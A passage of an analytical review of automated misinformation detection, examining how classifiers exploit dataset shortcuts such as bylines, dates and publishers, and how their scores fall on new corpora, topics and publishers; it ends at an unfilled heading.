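Meta's Community Notes cover little so far. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculated that 1.4 million American contributors had produced an average of only 0.036 published notes each. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Human judgement may adapt better than a detector, but it can't help with posts that nobody reviews.

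Some fact-checkers are handing more of the research to AI. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, ran an AI agent overnight on 82 photos from X. It traced many of them to older fact-checks and found that a picture supposedly taken in 2004 showed a video game edition released in 2005. Caulfield called the results "brilliant" but gave no error rate, and wrote that they still require "human validation". He predicts that every fact-checker will be supervising batches of AI checks by mid-2027.

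## What classifiers learn from the labelled corpora

A text classifier with a near-perfect score may have learned how people write false stories, or just patterns created by the way researchers collected the corpus. Several teams have tried to determine which, in some cases by giving the classifier none of the text.

### How a byline can give perfect accuracy

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 articles. The 500 true ones come from a news agency, and each begins "By Northern Wire". The 500 false ones come from hoax sites and have no byline. Suppose also that false stories really are worse sourced, so that 70% of them name no source for their main claim, compared with 30% of the true ones.

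A detector could classify 70% of the articles correctly from their sourcing alone, and all of them from the byline alone. The model therefore comes to rely on the byline, and once the loss is close to zero, learning about sources would reduce it very little. A random split doesn't expose the problem, because the true articles in the test set have the byline too.

The researcher then tests the detector on 200 new articles, 100 from Northern Wire and 100 from other sites, and half of each group is false. The detector labels every Northern Wire article true and every other article false, so its accuracy is 50%. The sourcing rule would still be 70% accurate.

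More articles of the same kind would not help. A detector that checked every fact and one that read only the byline would both score 100% on the original corpus, so training on it would not favour the one that checked facts. The two would give different answers only on a false article from Northern Wire or a true one from elsewhere.

ISOT comes close to this invented corpus. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) found the tag "(Reuters)" in 99.2% of its real articles and 0.04% of its fake ones. Each article also has a subject field, and the real and fake articles have no subject in common. A classifier that saw only this field reached an F1 of 1.0.

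With the subject field gone, Verma removed the Reuters tag and thousands of duplicate articles, which had put copies of 19% of the test items into the training set. F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words that the classifier relied on most, and F1 was still 0.926. The remaining signal was mostly house style. "Said" and the names of weekdays pointed to Reuters, while leftover web page text, such as "featured image", pointed to the fake sites. Correcting for one kind of word, as Zhu and colleagues did with a second model trained on names, would leave most of these cues in place.

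DistilBERT, a small transformer, relied on the shortcut even more than the best word-count classifier did. It scored higher on the ordinary test, with an F1 of 0.999 compared with 0.991. But on articles whose subjects were missing from the training data, its average precision, which measures how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the word-count classifier. Verma tested only one transformer, so larger ones might do better.

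### Where shortcuts come from

The most common cause is taking true and false items from different publishers. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, tested how much a classifier can gain from this. They used NELA, a corpus in which every article is labelled with its website's reliability rating. RoBERTa, reading titles and articles, was 96.9% accurate on a random split. The team then shuffled the ratings among the websites, so that they no longer reflected reliability, and the retrained model was still 95.0% accurate.

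With shuffled ratings, a classifier can do well only by recognising the website and remembering its label. RoBERTa's accuracy on websites missing from the training data was only 80.4%, which suggests that much of its original score with the real ratings also came from recognising sites, though the result with shuffled ratings doesn't prove this.

Fact-checkers' choice of stories can also create shortcuts. In FakeNewsNet, which takes its labels from fact-checking sites, the words most strongly linked to unreliable news included "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner". Zhou and colleagues explain that most of the unreliable items have clickbait titles about celebrities, while the reliable ones cover a wider range of subjects. A classifier trained on this data can therefore learn to label celebrity gossip as false.

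Rumour corpora have a different problem, because researchers often collect them event by event. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, describe how two widely used sets of tweets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, were built. Their creators took events that sites such as Snopes had checked, searched Twitter for keywords extracted from them, and gave every tweet about an event the same label. The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 tweets about it are labelled "true", and 78 contain his name.

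A random split puts tweets about the same event in both the training set and the test set, and some tweets in Twitter15 and Twitter16 are word-for-word duplicates. The classifier only has to associate "Paul Walker" with the label "true". When Wu and Hooi kept each event entirely in either the training set or the test set, the best accuracy fell from 90.2% to 44.3% on Twitter16 and from 89.2% to 42.8% on Twitter15. Guessing among the four labels would give about 25%.

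Labelling by event also produces errors. Snopes had rated a claim about the crash of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because its image was fabricated. The keyword search then picked up a tweet linking to a genuine Reuters photograph of the crash, and the tweet was labelled "false" in Twitter15.

Merging corpora gives classifiers another shortcut. Twitter16 combines tweets from several earlier collections to balance the labels. The tweets from one collection are all labelled "true", and they spread quickly and drew few replies and reposts. Wu and Hooi gave a simple classifier only the number of interactions and the time they spanned. It was 55.6% accurate on new events, better than any of the eight published models they tested. On PHEME, whose tweets come from a single source, the same classifier scored 26.9%.

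Wu and Hooi's remedy adds information about how each account writes, based on all its posts in the corpus. On new events, it beat the best earlier model by 19 points on Twitter15 and 21 on Twitter16, but by only 3 on PHEME. The method works because most accounts in Twitter15 post tweets with only one label. Reliable and unreliable accounts may really behave this way, but the pattern could also be a by-product of how the makers assembled the corpus. The small gain on PHEME makes that second explanation harder to rule out.

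### An audit of 75 corpora

*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such problems across the field. It gathered 75 datasets and examined 45 in depth, 36 of short claims and 9 of longer texts.

The first test used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, trained on the 40 most common words in each corpus, excluding words like "the". The second used only the item's date or the first three digits of a tweet's ID number, which reflect when it was posted. Each test covers only the corpora with the data it needs. The table gives macro-F1 for separating true from false items, and guessing scores about 0.5.

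| Corpus | 40 commonest words | Date or tweet ID |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 0.918 | 0.877 |
| BanFakeNews (news in Bangla) | 0.918 | 0.983 |
| TI-CNN (political news) | 0.891 | 0.781 |
| IFND (Indian news) | 0.822 | – |
| MM-COVID | 0.771 | – |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | 0.722 | – |
| TruthSeeker2023 | 0.668 | – |
| Twitter16 | 0.664 | 0.959 |
| Celebrity | 0.640 | – |
| Twitter15 | 0.622 | 0.856 |
| CT-FAN | 0.622 | – |
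| CoAID | 0.609 | 0.483 |
| Rumors (from Snopes) | 0.456 | 0.742 |
| MediaEval | – | 0.722 |

A supporter of the wording view could argue that some common words really are signs of falsehood, but nobody thinks an item's date is one. If the date predicts the label, the most likely reason is that researchers collected true and false items from different periods. In ISOT, for example, Verma found 2,926 fake articles from outside the period that the real ones cover.

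In TruthSeeker2023, a corpus of some 180,000 tweets, 10,620 of the tweets that mention Biden are false and 44 are true. All 2,584 that mention Harris are false. Trump is the exception among politicians, with 63% of the tweets that mention him true. The corpus was built by searching for tweets on each of about 1,400 PolitiFact claims and labelling them to match the claim. There are nearly 130 tweets per claim, so a few false claims about a politician can determine the labels of thousands of tweets. A classifier trained on them may learn to flag any mention of Biden as misinformation.

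In IFND, the word "fact" appears in 9,367 false items and only 17 true ones. The true items came from ordinary news outlets and many of the false ones from fact-checking columns, so the classifier is probably recognising the language of fact-checks, which a hoax on social media would not contain.

LIAR and FEVER passed the word test, with scores of about 0.4. Passing rules out only shortcuts that a random forest can find in 40 words. Thibault and colleagues could run the date test on only 19 corpora, because most of the others don't record when people made the claims.

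### Claims that no one could judge from the text

The same team asked whether the claims contain enough information to be checked. Eight people judged 1,230 claims from 29 corpora, and a language model judged 8,700. They sorted the claims into those a system could assess from the text alone, those it could assess with a web search, and those too vague to assess. One vague claim, that Covid-19 cases are going up because testing is going up, gives no place or date.

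All nine annotators, including the model, rated at least half the claims impossible to assess without search. In 24 of the 29 corpora, more than a quarter of the claims were impossible to assess even with search. The exceptions were FEVER, FEVEROUS, HoVer, FaVIQ and Climate-Fever. In the first four, people or programs wrote the claims from Wikipedia or existing questions, so those claims tend to be complete sentences about named things. The rumours and political statements that a platform has to deal with are mostly in the other 24 corpora.

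These judgements are uncertain, since annotators who looked at the same claim agreed only 77% of the time. They also saw only the claim, while LIAR, for example, includes details about the speaker that could make a vague statement checkable. A model that had memorised the relevant facts might not need to search for them. But a classifier that reads only the text has neither the speaker details nor the memorised facts, so if it still labels such claims correctly far more often than chance, it is probably using a shortcut.

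### Why the labels can mislead

Thibault and colleagues also tested a GPT-4 model from early 2024, now several generations old, with and without web search. They did not train it on the corpora, so it had little chance to learn their shortcuts. Without search, its F1 on Twitter16 was 0.558, far below the 0.959 that the forest reached from tweet IDs.

| Corpus | GPT-4 with search, F1 | GPT-4 without search, F1 |
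|---|---|---|
| Snopes Fact-news | 0.906 | 0.814 |
| LIAR-New (claims from 2021–2022) | 0.697 | 0.636 |
| IFND | 0.565 | 0.420 |
| FEVER | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| LIAR | 0.448 | 0.507 |
| PubHealthTab (health claims) | 0.308 | 0.493 |

Search raised the score on 14 of 24 corpora and lowered it on the other 10. Taken at face value, this is weak support for retrieval. The result also depends on an old model and one search system, and some of the answers may have been in GPT-4's training data.

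The labels are another reason for doubt. Two of the researchers read GPT-4's explanations for 100 LIAR-New claims that it had misclassified according to the labels. They judged 55 of the explanations not wrong, 30 wrong and 15 open to interpretation. For 70 supposed errors on MM-COVID, they agreed that 39 of the explanations were not wrong and that only 3 were wrong.

Some of these disagreements came from missing context. PolitiFact had rated one statement false because it appeared in a fake video, but the statement itself was true and did not mention the video. Others came from timing. A claim that Lysol's label said the disinfectant had been tested against the new coronavirus was false when fact-checkers reviewed it in 2020 but later became true. In FEVER, a model rejected the claim that Vietnam is a place because it is a country, which is poor reasoning more than a factual mistake.

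If a system scored 70% against the labels, and 55% of its apparent errors were sound, its real accuracy would be over 86%, provided the answers that matched the labels were also sound. Thibault and colleagues therefore treat label-based scores as a lower bound for systems that explain their verdicts. The size of the correction is uncertain because the two researchers were judging their own baseline and at first agreed on only 60% of the LIAR-New cases. Label-based scoring also distorts comparisons between prompted models and trained classifiers. A classifier can raise its score by learning a corpus's labelling habits, while a prompted model is marked wrong for a reasonable answer that doesn't follow them.

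The team tried replacing the labels with the output of a second GPT-4 model, which checked for contradictions between the system's explanation and the published fact-check. Its results matched the researchers' judgements 68% of the time, which is not often enough to make close comparisons reliable.

### Removing the clues from the wording

Another approach is to build a corpus in which true and false items sound the same. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, made two, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, from existing sets of questions and answers:

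1. Take a question with its correct answer, such as when anyone was last on the moon (December 1972).
2. Have a language model write a short, plausible wrong answer.
3. Use fixed grammar rules to turn the question into one statement with the right answer and another with the wrong one.
4. Run both statements through the same grammar-correction program.

The true and false statements differ only in the answer, so detectors can't use tone or layout to tell them apart. Detectors did only slightly better than guessing on these corpora, and their performance was up to 39.8% lower than on AntiVax, a corpus of tweets about Covid-19 vaccines. The change of subject and format may explain part of that drop, but detectors with any real ability to check facts would be unlikely to score so close to chance.

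Wan and colleagues also created shortcuts deliberately by having a language model rewrite the items in 16 corpora in two contrasting styles, for example with simple or complex words. In the training data, one style always went with true items and the other with false ones. In the test data, they swapped the styles. BERT's average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 7.0%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so BERT must have been following the style almost every time. The accuracy of two small prompted models, Mistral and Llama 3, hardly changed, but they had scored only 54% and 59% to begin with.

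The test is much harsher than ordinary use, where the link between style and truth is rarely perfect and seldom reverses completely. It shows how readily a classifier learns a shortcut, but not how often this happens with real posts.

One proposed remedy is to have a language model rewrite every item before it reaches the detector, both in training and in use. The table shows BERT's average accuracy.

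| Style difference added | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% |

Wan and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 838%, but the 838% is one detector's rise from 6.8% to 63.9%. None of BERT's results in the table returned to its original 78.1%, and on sentiment it still did worse than guessing. Where the added difference had done little harm, rewriting lowered scores by a few points. Rewriting a claim as a neutral summary also can't supply a fact the detector lacks, such as when anyone was last on the moon.

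### What remains of the wording view

High scores on these corpora are no longer good evidence that misinformation has a recognisable style. On ISOT, a classifier without access to the text did better than those that used it. But a corpus with a strong shortcut may also contain a weaker, genuine signal, like the poor sourcing in the invented example, and a classifier could score well without learning it. The trivia in NQ-Misinfo can't be used to test for such a signal, because no one wrote the false statements to alarm or persuade people.

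The evidence view has stronger support on plain factual claims. When a true and a false statement differ only in a date or a name, the detector can't tell them apart by wording and needs the fact itself. The fact could come from a retrieved document or a language model's memory, so these results don't show that retrieval is always necessary. They also don't show that it is sufficient, because the annotators found many claims too vague to check even with a search.

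A fair test of the wording view would need true and false stories from the same publishers. Verma suggests using articles that an outlet later corrected or retracted, but many of those would contain honest mistakes, and the argument for a recognisable style concerns deliberate deception. Websites that mix invented stories with accurate ones would be a better source, if each article were labelled instead of the whole site.

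## How far scores fall on a different dataset

Researchers can expose a detector's shortcuts by training it on one dataset and testing it on another that different people built from different sources. Scores usually drop sharply, often to about the level of guessing, though a few studies report much smaller losses.

### Three tests and how to read them

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on others. This imitates the situation of a team that has one labelled collection, say of election stories, and has to classify whatever stories come next.

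In a mixed-training test, researchers train the detector on a sample of every corpus and test it on the remaining items. This resembles the situation of a platform that has some labels for every subject it covers. The test gives little evidence about how well the detector generalises, because every test item comes from the same source as some of the training data.

A leave-one-dataset-out test trains the detector on all the datasets except one, then scores it on that one. Of the three tests, this is the closest to what happens when a company trains a detector on its whole archive and then uses it on a new subject.

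Papers usually report cross-dataset results as a matrix of training and test datasets. In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) tested detectors for items that pair text with an image. The table gives macro-precision (precision averaged across classes) in percent. Random guessing scores about 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
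|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 73.2 | 63.3 | 54.5 |
| MiRAGeNews | 62.6 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| VLDBench | 52.6 | 52.0 | 62.8 |

The diagonal holds the in-distribution scores. Along the middle row, detectors trained on MiRAGeNews lose 39 points when they move to VLDBench. But VLDBench is hard even for detectors trained on it, which average only 62.8. If M(a,b) is the score after training on corpus a and testing on corpus b, the drop has two parts:

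M(a,a) − M(a,b) = [M(a,a) − M(b,b)] + [M(b,b) − M(a,b)].

The first bracket, 25.5 points here, reflects how much harder the new corpus is. The second, 13.5 points, is the loss from not having trained on it. Comparing scores within a column, not along a row, gives this loss. It ranges from 8.3 points when a detector trained on MMFakeBench is tested on VLDBench to 36.3 points when one trained on VLDBench is tested on MiRAGeNews.

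Each cell is the average score of 225 detectors, one for every combination of five image encoders, five text encoders, three ways of merging their outputs and three classifiers. Design choices that helped on familiar data mattered much less on unfamiliar data. For example, the best image encoder's lead over the next best fell from 1.8 points to 0.2.

The corpora also differ in what detectors have to identify, which is AI-generated news in MiRAGeNews and disinformation in VLDBench. On MiRAGeNews, removing the images lowered detectors' scores by 22 points, compared with 6 for removing the text. The detectors may have learned to recognise generated pictures, which would be little help on VLDBench.

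### Twelve detectors on ten corpora

Dell'Oglio and colleagues ran all three tests and the ordinary in-distribution test on ten English text corpora. The smallest corpus has 326 political articles and the largest, ISOT, has 44,271. Subjects include celebrity gossip, Covid-19 and the Syrian war. The 12 detectors were three word-count methods, three neural networks trained from scratch, fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, the mixture-of-experts model MERMAID, and three prompted language models. The table gives median scores for some of the detectors.

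| Detector | Same corpus | Cross-dataset | Mixed training | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Convolutional network | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| DeBERTa | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| MERMAID | – | – | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Zephyr-7B, zero-shot | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

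The paper calls these scores F1, but they match accuracy when checked against the recall figures in its supplement. That makes the cross-dataset results look even worse, because a program that always gave each test corpus's more common label would have a median accuracy of 0.57, higher than any trained detector's. The comparison is slightly unfair to the detectors, since the program has to know which label is more common.

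ISOT was a particularly poor training corpus. DeBERTa trained on it averaged about 0.47 on the other nine, close to the 0.45 it would have scored by answering "fake" every time. Training on 500 celebrity stories worked better, with averages of 0.68 on other general corpora and 0.54 on corpora about a single topic or event. (The 0.68 is easy to misread. The paper puts training corpora in the columns of that table, but its own discussion at one point treats the figure as a score on the celebrity stories.)

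After mixed training, DeBERTa scored 0.98 on ISOT, though only 200 of its 2,000 training items came from that dataset. It reached 0.83 on ISOT even when trained only on the other nine corpora. One explanation is that ISOT's articles have features that separate real from fake news elsewhere, but a detector trained on ISOT alone doesn't have to learn them because the Reuters style is enough to identify the real articles.

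Pooling the test items can hide such differences. In a second mixed-training test, Dell'Oglio and colleagues trained on 40% of each corpus and tested on a pool containing 10% of each. DeBERTa scored 0.92 on the pool, 62% of which came from ISOT. It scored 0.99 on ISOT, but 0.59 on LIAR-PLUS and 0.49 on the corpus about the Syrian war.

### Leaving one corpus out

| Corpus left out | Most common label | Logistic regression | DeBERTa | MERMAID | Qwen3-32B, zero-shot |
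|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Cidii (Islamic issues) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| FakeVsSatire | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Fakes (Syrian war) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Horne (politics) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Infodemic (Covid-19) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| ISOT | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
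| LIAR-PLUS | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| NDF (Notre-Dame fire) | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| PolitiFact | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The paper's main table appears to contain copying errors, so Qwen3's scores on FakeVsSatire and Fakes and all the logistic regression scores are calculated from the recall figures in the supplement.

More varied training data helped DeBERTa somewhat, but on four of the ten corpora it did worse than always guessing the most common label. It labelled 95% of the real items in both Cidii and LIAR-PLUS as fake. Among the trained detectors, MERMAID was best or tied for best on six corpora, but it labelled nearly every Infodemic post as fake.

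MERMAID did badly in the mixed-training test, scoring 0.25 on Cidii. Dell'Oglio and colleagues attribute this to routing collapse, in which the gate sends almost every input to the same expert. To measure how unevenly the gate weighted the experts, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the experts' total weights divided by their mean. With ten experts, it is 0 if all have equal weight and 3 if one has all the weight.

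MERMAID's coefficient was 2.94 on ISOT, but this alone doesn't show a fault, since a good gate might send every ISOT article to the ISOT expert. The pooled test set gives better evidence because it had equal numbers of items from all ten corpora, so a gate that matched items to experts would have a coefficient near 0. MERMAID's was 2.42, the value it would have if one expert had about 83% of the weight and the others shared the rest.

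When Dell'Oglio and colleagues doubled the sample from each corpus to 200 real and 200 fake items, MERMAID's score rose from 0.47 to 0.68 on Celebrity and from 0.52 to 0.82 on Cidii, but fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on ISOT. MERMAID had far more data in the leave-one-dataset-out test, between about 27,000 and 71,000 items, which may be why it did better there. A team with a few hundred labelled items per subject would do better with DeBERTa.

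### Why the language models look steady

Qwen3's median stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 in all four tests, partly because it was used zero-shot. Changing the training corpus can't affect a model that isn't trained on it, so Qwen3's scores vary only with the test items. Its large lead over DeBERTa, whose medians on unfamiliar corpora were 0.54 and 0.60, is more informative than its steadiness.

Some of that lead could come from memorization, since the corpora are public and their items date from 2007 to 2021. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the effect is probably limited, because examples from other corpora lowered some of the models' scores. This argument is weak, since misleading examples could also lower the scores of a model that had memorized the answers.

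Few-shot scores depend a good deal on which examples are in the prompt. Dell'Oglio and colleagues used six examples per prompt. When they took the examples from other corpora, Qwen3's scores on Cidii had a standard deviation of 0.14 across three random draws. In the mixed-training setting, Zephyr's score on the pooled test set rose from 0.55 to 0.71 when they chose the six training items most similar to each test item. Many of those examples probably came from the test item's own corpus, so the gain may not carry over to a new corpus.

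On the Syrian war corpus and FakeVsSatire, Qwen3 did no better than always guessing the most common label. It labeled 99% of the satire in FakeVsSatire as fake, but satire is labeled real in that dataset.

### Two studies with better news

Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, found that old, simple methods transferred better to new datasets than transformers did. The study compared six of each on five datasets, using only headlines and short statements. The transformers were more accurate on the datasets they were trained on, with up to 99.9% accuracy on ISOT compared with 84.9% for AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees. On other datasets, most of the transformers' F1 scores were near 0.50, and AdaBoost and XGBoost, another method that combines trees, usually did better.

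The most notable results came from AdaBoost, which combines 50 rules that each use one word, such as "video" or "hillary". It had an F1 of at least 0.748 on both FakeNewsNet and a Covid-19 corpus, whichever of the other corpora it was trained on.

The choice of measure probably explains much of this. Only 12% to 26% of the headlines in those two corpora contain any of the words that AdaBoost had learned from ISOT, LIAR or a third collection. For the rest it gives a default answer, and Iceland infers that it labelled many of them real. The study appears to calculate F1 with real news as the class to detect, and about 75% of FakeNewsNet is real. A program that always answered "real" would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86 on FakeNewsNet, and an F1 of 0.80 on the Covid-19 corpus. AdaBoost could therefore have reached 0.748 without recognising any fakes.

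A further test on machine-written fake headlines fits this explanation. AdaBoost trained on the Covid-19 corpus detected only 17% of them. XGBoost trained on the same corpus detected 87%, but its F1 on the other corpora was very low, as it would be if it labelled most items fake.

Mousavi, Abdollahinejad and colleagues (2025), in *E-CaTCH*, report a much smaller drop in scores for a detector that reads text and images. The detector groups similar posts into events, tracks how each event develops and then classifies the event.

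| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy when trained on the test corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit (Reddit posts) | Indian elections | 88.2% | 89.8% |
| Fakeddit | Covid-19 tweets | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| Indian elections | Fakeddit | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Covid-19 tweets | Fakeddit | 89.1% | 95.5% |

If these results hold up, they are strong evidence that a trained detector can generalise. The third is especially surprising because a detector trained on Indian election images would be more accurate on Reddit posts than EANN, which scored 87.5% after training on them.

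The results could have several other explanations. Only about 20% of the Indian items are misinformation, so always answering "real" would give about 80% accuracy, and Mousavi and colleagues don't report recall or F1 for the transfer tests. They also don't run any other detector through these tests, so the three corpora may be easy to transfer between. Grouping may also help, because if most posts in a group have the same label, the detector has fewer events to judge and more material on each. They chose the number of groups partly by classification performance and don't say whether they did so again on the new corpus.

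The paper also doesn't explain why it dates the Indian items to between 2013 and 2021 but cites a dataset published in 2020. Sharma and Patil found much larger losses, but they used different corpora and simpler detectors that judge each item separately, so their results don't refute E-CaTCH. The code is public, so the most useful check would be to run E-CaTCH and a few ordinary detectors on the same transfers and report the recall for each class.

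### Detectors that retrieve evidence

A detector that compares claims with documents should depend less on patterns specific to one corpus. Usmanova and colleagues tested this by comparing nine systems on four corpora. Two were AVeriTeC and the social media posts of ClimateCheck. The others were SciFact, which contains biomedical claims written by experts, and ClimateFEVER, which pairs real climate claims with Wikipedia passages. Two of the systems, SANCTUARY and AIC CTU's winning entry, came from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, so the other three corpora were new to them. The table gives macro-F1.

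| Corpus | Guessing | SANCTUARY | AIC CTU | Logistic regression on the claim alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| SciFact | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| ClimateCheck | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| ClimateFEVER | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

On SciFact, SANCTUARY did far better than logistic regression, even though only logistic regression had trained on SciFact's labels. SANCTUARY's macro-F1 was higher on SciFact than on AVeriTeC, partly because SciFact has three labels instead of four and they are more evenly balanced. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 71% on AVeriTeC and 70% on SciFact, even though the claims changed from political to biomedical.

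On ClimateCheck, both competition systems scored slightly below guessing. The search was much harder there, with 394,269 scientific abstracts to look through instead of SciFact's 5,183. AIC CTU's top five results included 73% of the relevant documents on SciFact but only 10% on ClimateCheck.

Logistic regression beat both systems on ClimateCheck, but this is not a fair test of generalisation because it was trained on ClimateCheck's own labels. It was given no evidence, so it was probably using patterns in how the posts were worded.

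Accuracy also varied between datasets when a language model was prompted without evidence. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was 64% accurate on AVeriTeC but only 24% accurate on ClimateFEVER, about the same as guessing. It labeled more than 85% of ClimateFEVER's claims "refutes", although the correct label is "refutes" for fewer than 20% of them.

Retrieval makes detectors depend less on their training data, but they then also depend on whether the search works in the new subject. Small differences between the systems mean little, since Usmanova and colleagues treat gaps below about five points as label noise. When two language models reviewed 40 apparent errors, both classified 38% of them as labelling mistakes or debatable.

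### Too many changes at once

A low cross-dataset score shows that a detector failed on that corpus, but not why, because several things can change at once. When DeBERTa is trained on ISOT and tested on LIAR-PLUS, the labelling rules change, the texts go from full articles to single statements, the sources from news sites to politicians, and the period from 2016–2017 to 2007–2016.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of genre by comparing six corpora of news articles with four of posts or short claims. They conclude that a change of genre is an independent and substantial cause of failure. Their figures for DeBERTa support this only in part. After training on articles, it averaged 0.57 on other articles and 0.53 on posts and claims. But after training on posts and claims, it averaged 0.55 on articles, slightly better than its 0.52 on the other corpora of posts and claims.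 The two groups also differ in topic and date, so even a clear gap could not be attributed to genre alone.

When the two corpora that count satire as real were removed from the training data, average scores hardly changed, though MERMAID lost 0.15 on Celebrity and gained 0.13 on Cidii. How corpora label satire is therefore unlikely to explain the general failure, but other differences in labelling still could.

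The size of a drop can also mislead. DeBERTa's perfect score on ISOT came largely from a shortcut, so the model may never have been able to recognise fake news, and its fall to about 0.47 elsewhere doesn't mean it lost that ability. To find out which changes lower scores, researchers have to vary one and hold the others as steady as they can.

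## Which change does the damage: time, event, topic, publisher or politics

Researchers can isolate one kind of change by taking a single large corpus and choosing test items that differ from the training items in only one respect. If a detector trained on everything except election news does badly on election news, and the publishers, years and labelling rules are the same, the change of topic is probably the cause. The corpus has to be large enough to stay varied after researchers remove a whole topic or group of publishers.

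Verhoeven and colleagues built such a corpus, misinfo-general, with 4.2 million English-language articles from 488 publishers between 2017 and 2022. Each article inherits its publisher's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site. "Questionable" sources, conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, and satire count as unreliable, and all others as reliable.

### How the splits work

The articles come from the NELA collections. Classifiers can score well on these by recognising websites, so much of the cleaning was meant to make publishers harder to recognise. Verhoeven and colleagues traced articles to their original publishers and dropped news aggregators. They deleted duplicates and any article that shared more than 5% of its sentences with others from the same publisher. They also masked web addresses, Twitter handles and publishers' references to themselves. The cleaning reduced the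 collection from 7.2 million articles to 4.2 million. Some bylines and requests for donations remain.

They then divided the corpus in six ways, with a random split as the baseline:

- **Time:** train on one year and test on the same publishers' articles from other years.
- **Event:** train on articles that don't mention Covid-19 and test on those that do.
- **Topic:** sort articles into ten topics and hold out the smallest ones, about a fifth of the articles.
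- **Publisher:** hold out the publishers with the fewest articles, again about a fifth of the total.
- **Politics:** hold out every left-leaning or every right-leaning publisher, and train on the other side and the centre.
- **Type of misinformation:** hold out every "questionable" source or every conspiracy and pseudoscience site.

The detector is a DeBERTa model in which training changes only the classification layers on top and, very slowly, the vectors that represent individual tokens. A fully fine-tuned model might score higher on familiar articles but drop more on new ones. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), on which guessing scores 0.

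| What is new in the test set | Familiar articles | New articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Year | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Event (Covid-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
| Topic | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Publisher | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
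| "Questionable" sources | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

Even the baseline is modest. The scores on the random split imply that the detector misses about half of the unreliable articles.

The loss across years is hard to interpret. Detectors trained on 2020, 2021 or 2022 scored between 0.45 and 0.47 on all three of those years. Most of the low scores were on 2017, where detectors trained on later years scored 0.26 to 0.34. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the yearly collections differ more than the publishers' styles do, because scores were higher between years with more publishers in common. A detector's score doesn't seem to drop much over a year or two if the articles come from the same outlets.

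### A new event from familiar publishers

The Covid-19 result supports the view that detectors can learn cues from wording that still work on new events. None of the training articles covered the pandemic, and the news text used to pre-train DeBERTa ended in February 2019. The detector still did as well on pandemic articles as on familiar ones. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about earlier events. This result is better than UnifiedM2's on rumours about new events, but the detector's training data included articles from the same publishers.

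The detector could therefore have been recognising publishers rather than unreliable writing. To test this, the team trained the same model to name each article's publisher. This version had an MCC of 0.18 and an F1 averaged over publishers of only 0.04, because it could identify only the most prolific ones. Recognising individual publishers can't explain all of the detector's success, though the detector may have learned to recognise groups of similar publishers.

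The result is also weak evidence of whether the detector can judge claims about Covid-19. A publisher has the same label before and during the pandemic, so the correct answer never depends on facts about the virus. If a reliable newspaper printed a false statement about masks, the detector would be scored as correct for labelling the article reliable.

### Unfamiliar politics

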